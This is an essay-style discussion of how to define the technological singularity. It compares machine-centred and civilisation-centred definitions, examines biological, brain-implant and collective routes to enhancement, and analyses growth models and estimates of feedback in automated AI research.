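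Tegmark's scheme is much broader. In an extract from his book, published as Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, he defines life as any process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He chooses a broad definition so as not to exclude future machines or extraterrestrial civilisations. He then distinguishes the hardware of a living thing, which is roughly its body, from its software, which is everything it uses to process information and decide what to do:

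- *Life 1.0*, such as bacteria, gets both its hardware and its software from evolution. A bacterium can swim towards sugar, but it can't learn to.
- *Life 2.0* still gets its hardware from evolution but designs much of its software, mostly by learning. Humans are the main example.
- *Life 3.0* designs its hardware as well.

The ability to design its own software gives Life 2.0 a great advantage. Tegmark estimates that human synapses store about 100 terabytes of information and human DNA only about one gigabyte, so nobody could be born knowing what an adult knows. He allows for intermediate cases, and suggests that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

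Life 3.0 comes close to the civilisation-centred definition because both require an ability for self-design. Tegmark attributes this ability to life, though it isn't always clear whether he means individual organisms or living things taken together. Still, something could meet either definition without meeting the other. A species that could redesign its bodies once, but could then find no further improvements, would be Life 3.0 without sustained growth. Tegmark doesn't seem to count tools as hardware, since his examples of what no life can yet do include spaceflight without a spacecraft. A civilisation that kept its bodies as they were and improved its spacecraft for ever would therefore remain at Life 2.1 or so, but it could be well past the singularity on the civilisation-centred definition.

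Readers often take Life 3.0 to be about machines, and Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* describes it as superhuman AI. The book encourages this reading. Hanson complains that it has little about redesigning hardware and is really about AI that quickly rewrites its own software. In a passage Hanson quotes, Tegmark uses "singularity" for the tipping point at which machines become able to design AI, so that machines rather than humans drive further improvement. Tegmark's account of life is therefore close to the civilisation-centred definition, but his account of the singularity belongs with Good's.

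Huxley's essay is the best-known early statement of the transhumanist idea that humanity can take charge of its own evolution. He says the species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and not only through a few remarkable individuals. He shows surprisingly little interest in machines. He recommends methods such as education, better towns, population policy and techniques of spiritual development, and he sees no reason why people shouldn't learn mystical ecstasy as they learn tennis. Three years later, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, writing about adapting humans to space, proposed "participant evolution", in which people deliberately redesign the human body.

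The legal scholar Andrew Askland has objected that "directed evolution" is a misnomer, because evolution has no goal and transhumanists do. His objection seems right, but it applies only to the name, since the civilisation-centred definition can keep the idea of directed change without calling it evolution.

Huxley's idea falls short of the full definition for a different reason. He describes the task as the *fullest realization* of human possibilities, with "man remaining man", which suggests a fixed stock of potential that humanity could eventually use up. Sustained growth would also require creating new possibilities. Huxley does speak of creating them, but he ties them to human nature, so his idea would exclude a civilisation that changed its nature completely.

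The writer Blake Elias considers the term "technological singularity" too imprecise to be useful, and would replace it with the transition from dead to living technology. In his account, technology is now *allopoietic*, meaning that it makes things other than itself, and it would come alive on becoming *autopoietic*, meaning that it produces and maintains itself. His test is whether technology would carry on if all humans vanished. Today's data centres would rust, factories would stop and self-driving taxis would run out of charge.

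On Elias's account, technology gains independence from people. This requires neither growth nor choice. A factory that rebuilt itself unchanged for a million years would count as fully alive, even if it had never decided anything and the civilisation that built it were extinct.

However, Elias argues that technology is already out of human control, because individuals have little control over society and society has little control over its own inventing. If he is right, no civilisation's growth is self-directed, so under definitions that require self-direction, none could pass the singularity however capable it became. A defender can reply that direction comes in degrees. A government that funds vaccines and bans a pesticide is directing technology to some extent, even if it couldn't have predicted most of what its scientists found. But this reply leaves it unclear how much direction is enough.

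### Technological maturity and transformative AI

The singularity is easy to confuse with *technological maturity*, Bostrom's term for the state in which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. According to *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, usually have technological maturity in mind when they talk about desirable future development.

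Maturity is a level of capability near the maximum, while the singularity, on the civilisation-centred definition, is the point at which a civilisation gains the ability to raise its own capabilities. A civilisation could have that ability for thousands of years before it came close to maturity. It could also reach maturity without ever having the ability. Suppose that the visitors from another star hand over every technology that physics allows, all at once. The civilisation is now mature, but it never had the capacity to raise its own capabilities, and it never will, because there is nothing left to gain. On the civilisation-centred definition, it therefore never passes the singularity. This follows from requiring the enhancement to be self-directed, and some people will find it unacceptable.

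The two concepts also suggest different attitudes to stopping. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives for a long time but never reaches maturity, as one kind of existential catastrophe. A civilisation that passed the singularity and then chose to stay where it was for good would fit this description. The civilisation-centred definition leaves open whether that choice was catastrophic or wise, which depends on what makes a future good.

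Holden Karnofsky introduced the term *transformative AI* in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to guide the foundation's grants. It means AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industrialisation did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition underestimate the change it requires, probably because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which show a much larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

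LessWrong's *Transformative AI* notes that the term refers to the effects of AI on humanity, whereas AGI and superintelligence refer to what the AI can do. EA Forum's *Transformative development* describes a broader concept, which covers any development at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it involves machines. This still differs from the civilisation-centred definition, because it depends on effects rather than on a capacity for sustained growth. If AI multiplied the world's output by twenty and progress then stopped for good, that would be a transformative development, but it need not involve such a capacity. A civilisation that acquired the capacity and didn't use it might show no effects at all.

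Defining an event by its effects captures what most people care about, but effects are not much easier to pin down. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews several definitions of this kind and finds it far from obvious when a change would be comparable to the industrial revolution. Such definitions also can't be applied until the effects are known. Nobody in 1780 could have known how large the industrial revolution would be, and a civilisation deciding whether to go ahead would need to know where it stood beforehand.

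### The case for the definition

The best-known advantage of the civilisation-centred definition is probably its neutrality about means. Real enhancement is likely to mix methods. AI might find a drug that helps researchers concentrate, and the researchers might then design better AI, with new schools and scientific instruments also contributing. Applying a machine-centred definition requires separating the machines' share from everything else, while the civilisation-centred definition requires only that the whole process can continue and that the civilisation is choosing it.

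The neutral definition's "some means or other" doesn't specify a mechanism, so it gives no reason to expect rapid growth. Good's loop does give a reason, though a disputed one, and people can look for signs of it. The neutrality may also make little practical difference. Erden notes that writers connect AI with the singularity far more strongly than any other prospective technology, and that even advocates of nanotechnology often treat advanced AI as a prerequisite. If sustained growth always requires AI, the two kinds of definition will usually pick out events close together, though they would still define different things.

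The definition also applies to civilisations that are nothing like ours. AGI is a machine that can do roughly what humans can do, which is an odd milestone for a species whose ordinary members are much more or much less clever than humans. Machine-centred definitions could avoid this problem by comparing each machine with its makers, but that wouldn't work for a civilisation that, as far as its members know, has always consisted of machines. Machine intelligence would have been there from the start of their history, so its arrival could hardly be a turning point in it. The definition based on self-directed enhancement would still apply, because they could ask whether they had the capacity to go on improving themselves.

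The best argument for defining the singularity as a capacity for self-directed enhancement may be that this leaves room for choice. Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any attempt to hold back. He may be right, but his claim shouldn't be true by definition. If the singularity is the growth itself, a civilisation that could enhance itself but refrains hasn't reached it, and we have no word for what it has reached. Under the capacity definition, that civilisation has passed the singularity, and we can then ask what it ought to do, which is a sensible question only if it has more than one option.

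### Does it change the subject?

Many people would find all this interesting but unrelated to the singularity. The futurist Michael Anissimov, whom Danaylov quotes, holds that the original definition centres on greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress. He says it leaves out, among other things, life extension, biotechnology in general and "human-driven progress". Vinge would agree about human-driven progress, since he considered superhuman minds essential.

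Anissimov's claim is doubtful as a claim about origins. The von Neumann remark that Ulam recalled is decades older than Vinge's definition, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* treats it as canonical. The remark concerns technology, human life in general and the history of "the race", which is much nearer to a civilisation than to a machine. Vinge took von Neumann to be talking about human-driven progress. If the older meaning takes precedence, this evidence favours the civilisation-centred definition.

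The civilisation-centred definition doesn't fully match the remark. Ulam described "ever accelerating" progress, but the definition would also cover slow, steady growth. He also described a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, whereas under the definition they could continue if the civilisation preferred that. Anyone who cites von Neumann in support of the definition has to admit that it omits the two features that made the remark sound ominous.

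The age of a definition doesn't settle what the word means now, either. Most people who hear "singularity" today probably think of runaway machine intelligence, and announcing that humanity had passed the singularity by founding a well-run research council would mislead nearly everyone. The charge of changing the subject is therefore fair as a complaint about labels, and those who use the civilisation-centred definition should state it first. But the complaint doesn't count against the definition itself, because whether a civilisation can keep raising its own capabilities doesn't depend on what anyone calls the point at which it gains that capacity.

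## Enhancement through biology, brain implants and collective intelligence

A civilisation could gain the capacity for sustained self-directed enhancement without AGI only if something else could repeatedly raise its capabilities. The main proposals are to change human biology, to connect brains to computers, and to link people into groups that think better than their members do alone. Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence already included versions of all three.

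Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need machines either. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one participant rewrites it for an ultraintelligent person, who could produce even better people, and so on. Another replies that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer. A being much cleverer than the rest of its species may therefore not be clever enough to make something cleverer than itself.

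### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the biological method with the most quantitative estimates. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the genome of each embryo from a few of its cells, and implants the embryo with the best *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what this could do for intelligence. A blog post that explains their figures, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among the embryos of one couple, half the figure for the whole population. On that assumption, the best of ten embryos would on average score 11.5 points higher than one picked at random. The calculation is

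$$\text{gain} = \sigma \, e_n,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs and $e_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For ten embryos $e_n$ is about 1.54, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. It rises slowly as embryos are added, so the best of a hundred would gain about 19 points and the best of a thousand only about 24.

The weak point is $\sigma$, which can be as high as 7.5 only if the score picks up nearly all the genetic differences between siblings. In 2016 the blog post predicted that scores that accurate would be available within five to ten years, but they haven't arrived. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain at most 9 points with scores based on common variants, and about 3 with the best score available in 2016. Allowing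 for eggs and embryos that don't survive the process reduces that gain to less than one point. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the top-scoring embryo would be expected to be about 2.5 points above average.

Scores have improved only modestly since then. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, from late 2025, a score explains 12 percent of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25. If siblings have half the genetic variance of unrelated people, a score that good would give the best of ten embryos an advantage of 5 to 6 points. The true figure is probably lower, because such scores partly reflect family circumstances, which siblings share. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an upper bound of 6 points.

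Companies such as Herasight already offer embryo selection based on predicted intelligence. According to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, but also weigh health risks and other traits. Governments might prevent the practice from spreading, and *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) treats outright prohibition as one of the two main options. Shulman and Bostrom did not expect drastic effects within fifty years, though they thought large ones could build up over several generations.

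A more powerful version, *iterated embryo selection*, would fit many generations into a few years. Researchers would choose the best embryos from a group, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that each round would take six months or less. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* suggests the method could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, which for IQ would mean 30 points or more. Nobody can yet do it in humans, and the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

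The resulting children would also be less closely related to their parents, which might put parents off. A programme that started with too few donors would suffer from inbreeding.

Even if all of this worked, it isn't clear that the growth would last. Selection can only recombine variants that the donors already carry, so it must eventually run out of useful ones. Branwen thinks writing whole genomes from scratch could go much further, and he guessed from falling costs that a well-funded project might afford a human genome by about 2035. But someone would then have to work out which genomes, among those no human has ever had, would make a better mind.

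### Editing living people

The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, agrees that improvement from one generation to the next would be slow. He expects it to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and he denies that this would be a "Biosingularity". His explosion comes from adults who rewrite their own genes. They would do it with the help of narrow AI, meaning programs that are good at particular tasks but fall short of AGI:

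1. A person feeds genetic data into a program and simulates the effects of a possible change.
2. They adjust the change and simulate it again until the result looks good.
3. They insert the new genes into their own cells, one at a time at first, and later hundreds together.
4. With a better mind, they design better edits and better software, and begin again.

Pearce compares this to people customising open-source software. Only a small fraction of people would need to understand the underlying code, because everyone else could use simple editing tools. In this form of recursive self-improvement, people direct their own enhancement, and no machine has to be generally intelligent.

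Pearce's own example shows how hard step 2 might be. In 1999 Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same change could add a second one to dull pain. That change might have side effects too, and hundreds of changes would have far more possible interactions than anyone could check by hand.

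Pearce admits that proper trials of genetic enhancement in long-lived humans would take decades, and he expects people to go ahead without them. The speed of his intelligence explosion therefore depends on simulations replacing trials. A simulation would have to predict how a brain with several hundred altered genes would think. A program that did this accurately might be close to a working emulation of that brain, which would be AGI by most standards. Pearce needs software that can replace decades of testing without being a thinking machine itself, and it is unclear whether such software exists.

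Gene editing is also far behind what enhancement would require. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for his own rare mutation, which corrected a single DNA letter in his liver cells, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants. Branwen estimated a gain of a tenth of an IQ point, assuming about five safe edits worth 0.2 points each and a one in ten chance that a given variant is the cause and not a neighbour of it. His figures are for embryos, and an adult would presumably gain even less, since the brain has already developed. These limits may not last. Branwen has marked a related analysis, *Embryo Editing* (2016), as obsolete, mainly because of work that Peter Visscher and colleagues published in 2025 on editing many variants at once.

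### Merging with machines

Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky counted in the accelerating change school, is the best-known advocate of merging humans with AI. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he defines the singularity as the event in which humans merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and doesn't expect any rate of change to become infinite.

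He predicts that the merger will happen in stages. He expects an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, which means holding a written conversation that nobody can tell from a human's. In the 2030s, he predicts, people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of each mind will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by about 2045.

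Kurzweil's evidence is mostly a graph of how much computing a dollar buys, an amount he says doubles about every sixteen months. In the Science Friday radio interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he kept both dates, though he thought the first milestone would probably come early. He also gave 2029 as his date for AGI.

Kurzweil's definition differs from both of the main kinds. He forecasts AGI for 2029, sixteen years before the event he calls the singularity. If AGI arrived on time and everybody refused the implants, the singularity would have happened if defined as the arrival of AGI, but never by his definition. He also seems undecided about whether the singularity is the merger itself, as in the book, or the point at which people will *be able* to extend their thinking into the cloud, which is what the 2045 date means in the interview.

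Kurzweil's route to enhancement still involves AGI. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in a passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, expects people to engineer the brain interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". A civilisation that followed his timetable would already have built machines at least as capable as itself, so merging brains with computers this way can't show that enhancement works without such machines.

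Brain implants have made progress, but so far they restore abilities rather than extend them. In 2014 *SRG 4* cited devices that relieved Parkinson's disease, let locked-in patients communicate and controlled robot arms. In a trial published in 2021, a paralysed man wrote about 90 characters a minute by imagining that he was writing by hand. In 2024 another team reported on a man who had lost clear speech to motor neurone disease. His implant turned his attempted speech into text and got about 97 percent of the words right. Most healthy people can talk faster than either man could write with his implant.

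These devices detect movements that a person is trying to make. Kurzweil, by contrast, needs extra tissue or circuitry that does some of the thinking. Bostrom, in the chapter that *SRG 4* summarises, considered it unlikely that implants would produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and eyes and ears are already very good at getting information into the brain. A faster connection wouldn't help much if the brain can't process the information any faster. People also couldn't easily download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts differently.

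Kurzweil could reply that new cortical layers would remove the limit on thinking as well as on communication. That would answer the objection if anyone knew how to make a brain use such layers, but no trial has tested the idea.

### Networks of people and machines

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes people, computers and the links between them as an emerging *global brain*. He attributes superintelligence to the network as a whole, not to any single person or machine. The network solves problems by distributing them among its members, somewhat as a brain distributes work among neurons.

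Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, start from a similar picture. They treat society as a network of agents, which are mostly humans for now but could come to include cyborgs, self-driving cars, companies, and enhanced apes and dolphins. They think the interactions among agents matter much more than what each agent is like. The network grows through a feedback loop much like the one Erden describes, except that the changed surroundings also present new problems, which people need better understanding to solve.

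Farming is Veitas and Weinbaum's main example of "intelligence expansion". Once people knew how to grow food they could settle down, but settlements needed storage, tools, weather forecasts and ways to manage waste. Solving these problems produced more knowledge and specialisation, which allowed larger settlements with problems of their own. Veitas and Weinbaum contrast this with Good's intelligence explosion because expansion covers gradual growth as well as sudden jumps.

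The hoped-for result of this process is a World of Views, a society whose members hold many different worldviews, each built from parts that they can swap or share. Members govern themselves through temporary coalitions instead of fixed hierarchies such as nation states. This variety is meant partly as protection, because when a society changes faster than its members can understand, they act on unreliable models and small shocks can turn into disasters.

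This route fits the civilisation-centred definition in one respect, because it enhances a whole society. But Veitas and Weinbaum would replace the idea of a singular event with a continuous process that began with toolmaking about 2.5 million years ago. They therefore offer a mechanism for sustained growth without a turning point. It is also uncertain whether a society of temporary coalitions could choose its own enhancement, or whether many groups would each choose something different.

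People disagree about how far groups can improve without AGI. Bostrom lists better communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling information as possible improvements. One commenter in *SRG 4* thinks that organisations probably can't become much more intelligent than they are now. Another answers that a team of humans with ever better narrow AI has no upper limit, and the first replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Where the intelligence comes from would matter a great deal under a machine-centred definition of the singularity, but not under the civilisation-centred one, which allows any means.

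### How long one round takes

Growth depends on how much each round of enhancement adds and how long it takes. A round ends only when the improved people or machines can help with the next one. Iterated embryo selection is therefore slower than it looks, because the children still have to grow up after a few years of laboratory work. The round lengths below are rough estimates.

| Route | What one round involves | Length |
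|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, simple or iterated | Choosing embryos, then raising and educating the children | 20 to 30 years |
| Editing adults | Designing a change, testing it and inserting it | Decades with full trials, perhaps months with reliable simulation |
| Brain implants | Designing a device, testing it and operating on people | 5 to 10 years |
| Institutions and tools | Inventing something and getting people to adopt it | Years to centuries |
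| AI software | Training and releasing a new version | Months |

A hundredfold increase at 10 percent a round takes 49 rounds, as in the earlier example of machines that design machines. If each round is a human generation of 25 years, the increase would take over 1,200 years, which fits Pearce's estimate for inherited change. It would take about 245 years if each round is a new implant every five years, and about sixteen years if each round is a new software version every four months. Rounds also differ in size, and one round of iterated selection might add far more than one software release.

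Kurzweil's merger partly avoids the problem. If most of a person's thinking happened in the cloud, they could benefit from better computers without another operation, and only the biological part would stay the same.

### If machines get there first

One objection based on these figures is that machines will reach superintelligence long before biology makes much difference, so nobody needs a definition that covers embryos and implants. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 will be about two years old when Kurzweil expects AGI and eighteen when he expects the merger. Pearce acknowledges that software is also easy to copy, edit and test. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end.

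This forecast is quite convincing. Pearce answers that people will use each advance in AI to improve themselves, so that humans and machines improve together. But each round of human enhancement would have to become almost as short as a round of software improvement, and nothing in genetics so far suggests that it will.

The order in which human enhancement and AGI arrive also matters in practice. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that, apart from brain emulation, iterated selection might be the only way of amplifying human intelligence that could greatly improve the odds of getting safe AI before some arbitrary AGI. It left open whether the effect would be good. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, but they might also speed up AGI research more than safety research, because AGI research is easier to divide among many people.

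None of this decides between the definitions, because the order of arrival is only a forecast. If every state banned AGI research for a thousand years and used the time to enhance people, the forecast would be wrong. The result would be much like the genetically enhanced society described earlier, which counts as a singularity under one kind of definition but not the other, even if machines could have done it sooner.

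The civilisation-centred definition doesn't require fast growth, so the slowness of embryo selection is a less serious problem than the fact that it would run out of useful variants. Better tools and institutions are the most likely way to sustain growth without AGI, because people have been adding to them for thousands of years and show no sign of running out of improvements. But if this kind of growth is enough to meet the definition, our civilisation may have passed its singularity long before anyone thought of gene editing.

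## Sustained growth, explosive growth and the growth civilisation already has

An intelligence explosion has to be fast, whereas the growth in the civilisation-centred definition only has to be sustained. One equation covers both cases:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^p.$$

Here $C$ is capability and $t$ is time in years. The constant $k$ sets the basic pace, and the exponent $p$ sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Treating capability as a single number is a large simplification, but it makes disagreements about rates much easier to state.

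Suppose that $C = 1$ at the start and $k = 0.03$ a year. Capability then grows at first by 3 percent a year for every exponent, but the curves soon diverge.

| Exponent | Formula for $C$ | $C$ after 100 years | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | $(1 + 0.015t)^2$ | 6.25 | 28, 39 and 55 years |
| $p = 1$ | $e^{0.03t}$ | About 20 | 23 years each |
| $p = 2$ | $1/(1 - 0.03t)$ | Infinite after about 33 years | 17, 8 and 4 years |

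With $p = 2$, capability has reached only 100 after 33 years, and it becomes infinite four months later.

Growth with $p = 0.5$ or $p = 1$ is sustained, because capability eventually passes any given level. With $p = 0.5$, this happens even though the yearly growth rate falls from 3 percent to 1.2 percent over the first century. Growth is explosive only if $p$ is greater than 1, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before.

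When each gain is half the previous one, as in the earlier example, improvement never stops, but capability never passes a fixed ceiling. To exclude such cases, the definition of "sustained" growth should require that capability can keep rising past any level short of the limits set by physics.

An explosion need not be sustained either. Nothing real becomes infinite, so any growth with $p$ above 1 must eventually stop following the equation, and it may level off. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A hyperbolic curve fitted to the trend in 1960 would reach an infinite population in 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

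An exponent above 1 does not guarantee fast growth. Capability becomes infinite after $1/((p-1)k)$ years, which is more than 3,300 years when $p = 1.01$ and $k = 0.03$. Ordinary exponential growth with $k = 0.7$, which doubles capability about every year, would be far more dramatic for anyone living through it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly says that AI research can progress rapidly without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

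### Weak and strong singularities

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses an equation of the same form and defines a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. A weak singularity is a level that machines could reach through linear or even slower growth, while a strong singularity requires an exponent above 1.

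In Kendiukhov's basic model, humans design the machines until the machines match them, and growth up to that point is exponential. Machines then take over the design work, and the exponent becomes 2. For example, he supposes that computing power doubles every 18 months and that humans start out a hundred times ahead. The machines catch up in about ten years, and the strong singularity follows 2.2 years later. If humans started a thousand times ahead, it would take only about five years longer.

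These dates depend heavily on the exponent. Kendiukhov also considers a case where the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Growth then keeps speeding up but does not become infinite in finite time, so there is no strong singularity.

Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because it avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so people using different scales can disagree about which kind of growth is happening. But if a quantity becomes infinite after 33 years, so does its logarithm. The drawback, which Kendiukhov accepts, is that a strong singularity can't literally happen. He treats the date at which the quantity would become infinite as a sign of an abrupt change of regime.

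Sustained growth in the civilisation-centred definition matches neither of his kinds. A civilisation could keep growing with $p = 0.5$ and never build a machine as intelligent as its members. It could also build one that surpassed them and then find no further way to improve anything.

### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively for long. One is that such an extraordinary claim needs many excellent arguments to support it.

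People who expect a singularity can defend a more modest claim instead. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader proposes calling it a singularity if the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade. That takes growth of about 26 percent a year, and if the rate stayed constant, the exponent $p$ would be only 1. A commenter defending the paper distinguishes *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. In the equation, a jump raises $k$, while continuing acceleration requires $p$ to exceed 1. The modest claim might be true, but Thorstad could accept it without changing his mind.

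Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are taken, like fish in a pond. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

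This point is aimed partly at Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom divides skilled design effort, which he calls optimisation power, by recalcitrance, the amount of effort that each unit of improvement takes:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant effort had been doubling computing capacity every 18 months. If so, recalcitrance falls as capacity rises, since the same effort produces ever larger gains. Once machines do the design work themselves, effort also rises with capacity, and the two effects together give $p = 2$. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

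Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry sustained Moore's law only by devoting far more labour and capital to research.

He is right about the history, but the correction weakens Bostrom's conclusion less than one might expect. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times. If an eighteen-fold increase in effort sustained this, the effort required grew only as roughly the fifth root of capacity. So if machines did the research, and their contribution grew in proportion to their capacity, effort would rise much faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The exponent would be about 1.8 instead of 2, and growth would still be explosive. Another commenter on Harris's summary points out that economic models can also produce hyperbolic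 growth despite strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can replace most labour and growing output can pay for more AI. The paper's defender concedes that diminishing returns aren't decisive.

The calculation assumes that a machine with twice the capacity does twice as much research. Thorstad challenges this assumption in his argument about sublinear growth. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If research ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power, it will eventually grow more slowly than even the fifth root, and growth will slow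 down.

This seems to me the strongest of the objections on its face, but part of it may come from the choice of scale.

Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another should score about ten times as much, however good both are, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a fixed opponent. Much of the dispute about explosive growth depends on whether research ability is more like the rating or more like the odds, which is an open question.

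Thorstad's remaining objections concern limits. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time becomes negligible and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. One commenter replies that the inputs to AI research can partly replace one another, so researchers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it. This works for some shortages but not for others, such as a lack of power stations.

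Growth also faces physical limits, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits rule out a strong singularity but not a large finite rise, so the objection matters only if the limit is fairly low. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but much less reason to expect this soon.

### Measuring the feedback in AI research

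One of the commenters asks what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of an actual explosion. The obvious candidate is a measurement of the feedback itself. Economists usually start from a model of the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of AI algorithms and $R$ is research effort. The constant $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Their ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is the return to research effort. If AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips do proportionately more of it, the exponent on $A$ becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$. This exceeds 1 exactly when $r$ does.

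*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses an estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues that $r$ is about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious about the same research, saying that returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence isn't conclusive. Even a reliable value of $r$ wouldn't determine the speed of growth, which also depends on $\lambda$. With $r = 1.25$, the exponent is 1.2 if $\lambda$ is 1 but only 1.08 if $\lambda$ is 0.4.

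In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the software loop, which Forethought treats as the classic scenario, could overcome diminishing returns once AI did all the research. In a sequel later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

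Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

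Limits on computing power and training time could hinder explosive growth. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and it is unclear how far developers can avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model.

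These estimates describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or more chips, they calculate that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

1. The return to research. They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
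2. The extra research effort that comes from a more capable model. This is the quantity they know least about.
3. The extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. They put this at about 6.5, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

The missing quantity must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent. One point is the gap between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

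To see whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

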